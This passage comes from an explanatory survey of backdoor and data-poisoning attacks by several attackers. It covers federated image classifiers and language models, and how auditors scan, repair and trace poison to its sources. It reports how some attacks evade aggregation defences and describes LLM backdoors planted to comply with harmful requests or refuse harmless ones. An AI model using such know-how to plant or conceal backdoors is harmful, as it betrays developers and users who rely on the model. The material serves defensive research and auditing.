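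Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, show that this conclusion rests on an unfair comparison. The original experiments compared four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, to one attacker with all of it, so the larger group also sent more poison. None of the 19 studies they reviewed compared attackers using a split trigger to the same number of attackers using the full one.

That comparison covered 875 federated training runs on image classifiers. Adding attackers who all used the full trigger raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. When the number of attackers stayed the same and both sides of the comparison were equally well tuned, splitting the trigger changed attack success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Splitting helped when the pieces were far apart in the picture, but not when they were close together, as in the original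 attack. In one set-up, a single attacker who sent poison four times came within 6.1 points of the attack success of four attackers.

Splitting the trigger didn't hide the attackers either, since the aggregation defences that Lian and colleagues tested filtered out split and full triggers about equally well. One possible reason is that all the attackers still wanted the same label, so their updates changed the network's last layer in similar ways. Fung and colleagues compare only that layer in deep networks. A defender should therefore worry more about how many attackers share a target label than about how they divide the trigger.

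The pieces also worked by themselves. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece was typically 86% as effective as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. The attackers had planted several overlapping backdoors, although they had planned only one.

### Attackers who don't cooperate

FoolsGold treats independent attackers as separate lone attackers because they push the model in different directions. Experiments with independent attackers are fairly recent. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports successful backdoors in tests with up to eight attackers, each with their own trigger and target class.

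Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Infighting in the Dark*, found that ordinary attacks interfere with one another. They simulated 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random in each round. Three of the 100 clients were attackers, each with a different target class. They could send poison during a 100-round window, so each was picked about ten times in that period. The table shows average attack success on CIFAR-10.

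| Attack | No defence | FoolsGold | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backdoor | 31.9% | 32.5% | 1.6% |
| Neurotoxin, designed to outlast honest updates | 53.0% | 80.9% | 1.9% |
| A3FL, designed to resist removal | 99.5% | 95.3% | 78.2% |
| Mirage, designed for independent attackers | 99.5% | 97.4% | 92.3% |

The average was 31.9%, but one attacker did well and the other two did badly, with almost 88 points between the best and the worst. Li, Zhao and colleagues explain that the model represented all the triggered pictures in much the same way, as images unlike any normal class. It could attach only one label to that group, and the dominant attacker chose it. All three attackers used the same kind of trigger, as did those in Datta's experiments, so this result supports the suggestion that similar triggers caused the collapse there.

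Mirage, the paper's own attack, avoids the conflict by adapting each trigger until the model represents the triggered picture like a genuine member of the target class. The attacks then need not conflict, even though no attacker knows about the others. Average success stayed above 98% with one to five attackers, and with three it was still above 90% about 900 rounds after they stopped sending poison. A3FL did almost as well without a defence, so the conflict is a weakness of older attacks and developers cannot rely on it.

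FoolsGold had almost no effect on the plain attack, as expected when the attackers have nothing in common. With Neurotoxin, average attack success was higher under FoolsGold than without it, possibly because the server discounted honest clients who resembled one another. Multi-Krum stopped the two older attacks but not the newer ones, whose updates presumably look more like honest ones.

Each time the server picked these attackers, they received the current model and could adjust their triggers to it. A freelancer in the invented inventory only submits examples and has to guess how the model will respond. The results are therefore a warning mainly for federated systems.

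Partition and vote would limit the damage even there. If the 100 clients were split into pairs and each pair trained its own model, the three attackers could corrupt at most three of the 50 votes, however well they adapted their triggers. But each model would learn from only two clients' data.

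## Auditing the trained model and tracing poison to its sources

Poison can get past all of these defences, so an auditor should also examine the model after training. With access to the model's parameters, the auditor can scan it for signs of a backdoor, try to repair it, or monitor its inputs for triggers. If an attack has already happened, the auditor can try to trace it to the training examples that caused it, provided the developer kept the data and a record of who supplied it.

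After finding one backdoor, an auditor can roughly estimate how many remain by training a copy of the model on the same data plus ten harmless test backdoors. If a scan of the copy finds six of those ten, and also three that the auditor didn't plant, it seems to detect about 60% of backdoors. That would suggest a total of 3/0.6 = 5 backdoors that the auditor didn't plant, with two still hidden. This estimate is probably too low, because a real attacker may hide a backdoor better than the auditor does. Software testers use the same method with deliberately planted bugs.

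### Scanning and repairing a model with ten triggers

Li and colleagues ran four scans on their image classifiers with ten triggers. One was Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that an unusually small trigger can make the model predict. The others were MMBD, UMD and RNP-U, the last of which makes the network unlearn ordinary features before it looks for backdoors. They scored each scan by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect scan scores 1.

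All four scans did well when the ten triggers shared one target label. AUROC fell by nearly 50% when each trigger moved a picture's label to the next class in the list, and by nearly 40% with random labels. If the scores started close to 1, they would have dropped to roughly 0.5 and 0.6, little better than guessing. None of the scans could identify the target labels under either scheme. Neural Cleanse needs one class to stand out from the rest, but the next-class scheme makes every class a target. Random labels come close to doing the same. If each of the ten triggers has one random target, they cover about 6.5 of the ten classes on average.

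Li and colleagues also tried five repairs, each using 500 clean pictures. Fine-tuning continues training the model on them. Fine-pruning does the same after removing neurons that clean pictures barely activate. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model and trains the original to imitate the copy's internal responses. Adversarial neuron pruning removes the neurons that are most sensitive to small disturbances. The Anti-Backdoor Model uses the way triggers interact and leaves the original network unchanged. The table gives the average attack success that remained on CIFAR-10 when poison made up 10% of the training set.

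| Repair | Clean accuracy | One label for all triggers | Next class in the list | Random labels | Strongest trigger left, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% to 94.0% | 98.21% | 82.45% | 88.33% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 91.1% to 91.8% | 79.85% | 70.31% | 86.28% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 83.0% to 87.6% | 65.09% | 64.26% | 80.07% | 99.11% |
| Neural attention distillation | 85.4% to 87.2% | 30.79% | 53.54% | 62.88% | 99.11% |
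| Adversarial neuron pruning | 85.3% to 86.6% | 9.74% | 67.54% | 79.12% | 100% |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 89.2% to 89.5% | 23.67% | 49.30% | 68.05% | 87.50% |

(A few of these averages are off by about two points from what the figures for the individual triggers give. The paper's text also puts the Anti-Backdoor Model's next-class result at 58.7%.)

No repair method removed all ten triggers. Adversarial neuron pruning did reduce the success rate of the single-pixel trigger to 0% when all the triggers shared a label, despite the paper's claim that no method fully eliminated any trigger. In the same model, a striped pattern still worked 42.86% of the time.

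Repairing a model can strengthen some of its backdoors. With random labels, adversarial neuron pruning cut the success rate of a trigger that slightly warps the picture from 100% to 3.04%, but raised that of an adversarial-noise trigger from 39.41% to 83.55%. An auditor who knew only about the warping trigger would have reported a near-perfect repair. After any repair, the auditor should therefore retest every known trigger and scan the model again.

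Li and colleagues don't report the same repairs on models with a single trigger, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the number of triggers. In their preliminary tests of combined methods, unlearning the backdoors and then applying fine-tuning or adversarial neuron pruning brought attack success to 3% or less, with clean accuracy above 90%. They don't break these results down by trigger or labelling scheme, and one would want that breakdown before relying on the combined methods.

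Attackers can also combine several triggers in one picture. Li and colleagues trained a model on pictures with four triggers blended together. When used alone, two of these triggers worked 52.86% and 21.37% of the time. An auditor who finds a pattern that works about half the time may have found only part of a larger trigger.

### Looking for something that all backdoors share

An auditor who doesn't know how many backdoors there are would like to remove them all in one step. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for an internal mechanism that would make this possible. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's activations as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each backdoor, they gave the same triggered prompts to the original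 model and the backdoored one, and computed the average shift in every feature:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_p\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(p)\right]$$

Here $z_i(p)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on prompt $p$. They kept the ten features that shifted most. In Qwen3-8B, whose autoencoder has about 65,000 features, five features were in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. Three randomly chosen sets of ten would almost never overlap.

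Some of this overlap may come from ordinary fine-tuning, because the comparison picks up its effects as well as those of the backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this unlikely because the triggers and attack pipelines differed, but six of their seven backdoors on Qwen3-8B came from the same kind of fine-tuning. Repeating the comparison with a model fine-tuned in the same way on only clean examples would settle the question.

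Changing the features directly gives better evidence. The team added a multiple of a feature's direction $d_i$ to the model's activations, $h' = h + \alpha d_i$, with a negative $\alpha$ to suppress the feature. The table gives the reduction in attack success for the two most useful features and for whichever of the five worked best.

| Backdoor | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 | Best of the five |
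|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 98% | 89% | 98% |
| Print a fixed threatening message | 8% | 97% | 100% |
| Refuse everything without a password | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse harmless requests | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Give unsafe advice about one country | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Misjudge sentiment, by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% | 96% |
| Misjudge sentiment, by editing parameters | 42% | 5% | 42% |

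The features came from the first three backdoors, so the last four are the fairer test. (The password case works in reverse, because its trigger restores normal behaviour.) No feature worked on every backdoor, and an auditor who didn't know what the backdoor did wouldn't know which feature to suppress.

Amplifying a feature may be more useful in an audit. Amplifying one of the five made the sentiment backdoor's behaviour appear on 89% of prompts that lacked the trigger. An auditor could amplify each shared feature in a suspect model and look for strange behaviour, but would need to run the same test on a clean model, since strong enough amplification may disturb any model.

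Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a monitor to tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones, using only the harmful-requests backdoor, and then tested it on the others. The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, including results on the backdoor used for training. For the backdoor planted by editing parameters, the average was 0.52. If one prompt in 10,000 carried a trigger, a monitor that caught 80% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary ones would raise about 2,500 false alarms for each correct one.

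Their other defence, concept ablation fine-tuning, works during training. It suppresses the shared features while the model learns from suspect data, to discourage the model from building a backdoor on them. In Qwen3-8B, this cut attack success from 95% to 3% for harmful requests and from 100% to 8.6% for sentiment. Backdoors that cause refusals were harder to prevent, and in the smallest Gemma model, attack success for the unsafe-advice backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. The team reports that the method preserved general ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. However, the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with or without the method, the same as guessing among four options, so the test does not show whether the method reduced their ability.

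The researchers trained each backdoor into a separate model. Nobody has shown that one intervention can weaken several attackers' backdoors in the same model, though it might if they all depended on the same features. Some backdoors don't use the shared features at all. In one test, a model learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and then favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five features barely responded to that backdoor and didn't reliably control it.

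### Planting backdoors to remove a backdoor

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, remove an unknown backdoor by adding two known ones:

1. The defender trains the suspect model to give a harmless fixed answer to two triggers of the defender's own choosing. An extra penalty pulls the model's internal representations of the two triggers together.
2. Inputs with the attacker's trigger tend to end up in the same region of the last layer, so the model gives the defender's answer to them too.
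3. The defender trains the model to respond normally to the two known triggers. This largely removes the attacker's backdoor as well.

They tested this on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a word, a phrase or a paragraph as the trigger. Average attack success fell from about 97% to 4.41%, and the worst single result was 9.2%. Average attack success was still about 74% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data and about 19% after Fine-Mixing, the best alternative. Accuracy on the task, judging the sentiment of film reviews, barely changed.

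The tests appear to use one unknown backdoor per model, so they don't show whether the method can remove several at once. It might, because the defender never needs to know the attacker's trigger or target, and new triggers often overwrote old ones when Li trained on them successively. But when Li trained on ten triggers together, the network formed a separate cluster for each trigger in two of the three labelling schemes, so two new backdoors might absorb some of those clusters and leave the rest. Some of Li's overwritten backdoors also came back after further training. Researchers could test the method on a model with five or ten unknown backdoors, checking for them after the repair and again after some ordinary fine-tuning.

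### Why removing one source at a time can mislead

An auditor who knows a trigger can try to find out who planted it by retraining the model without one contributor's data at a time and checking whether the backdoor disappears. This works when one attacker supplied all the poison, but when several attackers planted the backdoor together, the auditor may wrongly clear all of them.

Suppose three accounts each supply 200 examples with the same trigger, and the backdoor needs 250.

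| Hostile accounts left in the data | Poisoned examples | Does the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 600 | Yes |
| Any two | 400 | Yes |
| Any one | 200 | No |
| None | 0 | No |

Removing any one account leaves 400 examples, and the backdoor stays, so each account looks harmless. The backdoor disappears only when the auditor removes two accounts at once. As with the resellers, the three account holders need not have planned this.

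Larger groups of accounts are harder to expose. If $k$ accounts supply $c$ examples each and the backdoor needs $N$ examples to work, the auditor has to remove $k - \lceil N/c \rceil + 1$ accounts to make the backdoor fail. When two accounts are enough for the backdoor to work, the auditor has to remove two accounts from a group of three but four from a group of five. Testing the group of five in pairs would therefore clear everybody, just as testing single accounts would.

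Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, solve the problem by asking how much a contributor adds to every possible group of the others. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the data from group $S$ produces a working backdoor and 0 when it doesn't, contributor $i$'s share among $n$ contributors is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \text{others}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

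Another way to get the same answer is to add the contributors one by one in every possible order and note which one makes the backdoor start working. Of the three accounts, it is always the second one added. Each is second in two of their six possible orders, so each gets one third. Honest accounts get zero, however many there are.

The shares don't measure how much poison anyone supplied. If the third account had supplied only 100 examples, any two accounts together would still reach 250, and each account's share would still be one third. Real backdoors don't switch on at an exact count, so $v$ should be the attack success rate averaged over a few random seeds.

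### The cost of testing groups

For the 200 accounts in the invented inventory, removing one account at a time takes 200 training runs. Testing every pair takes 19,900 runs, or more than two years on one machine at an hour per run. Testing every group of four takes about 65 million runs, and computing an exact Shapley value requires a run for each of the $2^{200}$ possible groups.

The usual shortcut is to sample random orders instead of going through all of them. If adding poison never weakens the backdoor, the auditor also doesn't have to train a model after every arrival, because a search that halves the list each time finds the account whose arrival makes the backdoor work in about eight runs. If the results are clear, every order in the example exposes one of the three hostile accounts, and ten orders (about 80 runs) have roughly a 95% chance of exposing all three. Near the threshold,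 where the outcome depends on the random seed, the search could point to an honest account, so the auditor should repeat any run that leads to an accusation.

Other shortcuts avoid retraining altogether. The auditor can make the existing model unlearn a group's data, or use influence functions, which estimate mathematically how a prediction would change without one training example. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tried influence functions on a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10. Precision (the share of flagged examples that really are poison) and recall (the share of the poison that the method flags) were both below 69%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. The researchers attribute the poor accuracy to poison working as a group, so that a single example contributes little. This is the same difficulty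 as in the three-account problem.

### Tracing an attack by its effect

Shan and colleagues therefore group examples by their effect on the model, without looking at who supplied them. They start from one observed attack: the input $x_a$ and the wrong label $y_a$ that the model gave it.

1. For every training example, a program calculates how the model's last layer would change if the model unlearned that example.
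2. A clustering algorithm splits the examples into two groups with similar effects.
3. The program fine-tunes the model to unlearn one group while remembering everything else, then checks the attack again. If the loss on $(x_a, y_a)$ hasn't risen, the attack still works at least as well as before, and the program clears that group.
4. It splits the remaining examples again and stops when it can't clear any more. Whatever is left is the suspected poison.

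The check in step 3 clearly distinguishes the poisoned group from clean ones. For the CIFAR-10 backdoor, the loss on the attack was 0.09 before unlearning. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a clean group and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned the poison. In the three-account example, all 600 poisoned examples should fall into one group, and the developer could then use its records to identify all three accounts.

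The researchers tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, eight with images and one with malware, and traced 1,000 incidents for each. Precision was between 98.4% and 99.8%, and recall between 96.8% and 99.9%. On one GPU, a trace took about 11 minutes for the CIFAR-10 backdoor and three and a half hours for 2.6 million face photographs. The method never attributed an incident to the training data when the cause was an ordinary mistake or an input altered to fool a clean model.

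Even so, a precision of 99.5% can lead to false accusations. The CIFAR-10 backdoor used 5,000 poisoned pictures, so the method would also flag about 25 clean ones. If 90 honest contributors had supplied the clean pictures in equal shares and the errors fell at random, about a quarter of those contributors would have at least one picture flagged. The auditor should look at the share of each contributor's data that the method flags and ignore isolated flags.

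How well tracing works against several attackers depends on how they are related. Shan and colleagues wanted high recall partly so that a trace would find everyone involved in a joint attack. They also trained two triggers with the same target label into one model and put both in the attack input. Precision and recall stayed above 98.4%, because examples with the same target had similar effects on the model. For the same reason, a trace might group two unrelated attackers who happened to choose the same label, so it isn't evidence that the people it finds worked together.

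The method traces only the data behind the incident it starts from, and other independent attacks are explicitly out of scope. Ten independent attackers therefore require ten traces, and an attacker who hasn't used a trigger yet leaves no incident to trace.

Attackers might also try to defeat the trace. When Shan and colleagues split one attack's poison into two groups that were as different as possible, precision and recall stayed close to 97% in the case they describe in detail. A more serious risk is a false flag, where an attacker designs an incident so that the trace leads to an innocent supplier. The researchers recommend that a person confirm any result before anyone acts on it. They assume that poison makes up at most half of the data, and they didn't test language models, where the harmful output may be a whole text instead of a wrong label.

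In federated learning, a trace can identify only clients, not individual training examples. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe a method that also starts from a misclassified input. They report that it worked on five datasets. *UTrace* (2024) covers tracing in private collaborative learning, a closely related setting.

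### What an audit report should state

"We found no backdoors" is of little use unless the reader knows what the auditor looked for. The right-hand column gives invented entries for the developer with 200 accounts and two vendors.

| Item | What to state | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements of attackers | Which ones the auditor simulated, and with how many attackers | One account; five accounts with a shared trigger; ten accounts with separate triggers |
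| Entry points | Which sources of data the tests covered | The fine-tuning set and one vendor's preference pairs |
| Amount of poison | The count for each trigger and in total, and the dataset it went into | Shared trigger: 2,500 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples. Separate triggers: 500 each, 5,000 in total |
| Attack success after the final stage | A figure for every trigger, for one attempt and for repeated attempts | Shared trigger: 61% with one attempt, 94% with 32. Separate triggers: eight below 5%, the others 22% and 38% with one attempt |
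| Data discarded | How much the filters removed, and whose | 40,000 examples, including half of those in the two rarest languages |
| Not tested | Specific gaps | Poison in the pretraining text; the second vendor; attackers who know the filter |

An audit report should give the attack success rate for each trigger, because an average can hide a backdoor that works almost every time, as it did in Li's repaired models. The auditor should measure these rates again after any repair and report them with clean accuracy and the number of random seeds. If the auditor planted test backdoors to check the scan, the report should also state how many the scan found.

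If the auditor traced an attack, the report should give the incident that started the trace and the share of each suspect's data that the method flagged. It should also state whether the auditor removed suspects' data one at a time or in groups, because a vendor may still have supplied poison even if removing its data alone made no difference.

The list of things not tested should be specific enough for someone else to act on. A developer who reads "We did not test a shared trigger across the fine-tuning set and the second vendor's preference pairs" knows which experiment to run next. "Further risks may remain" is too general to help, because it is true of every model.
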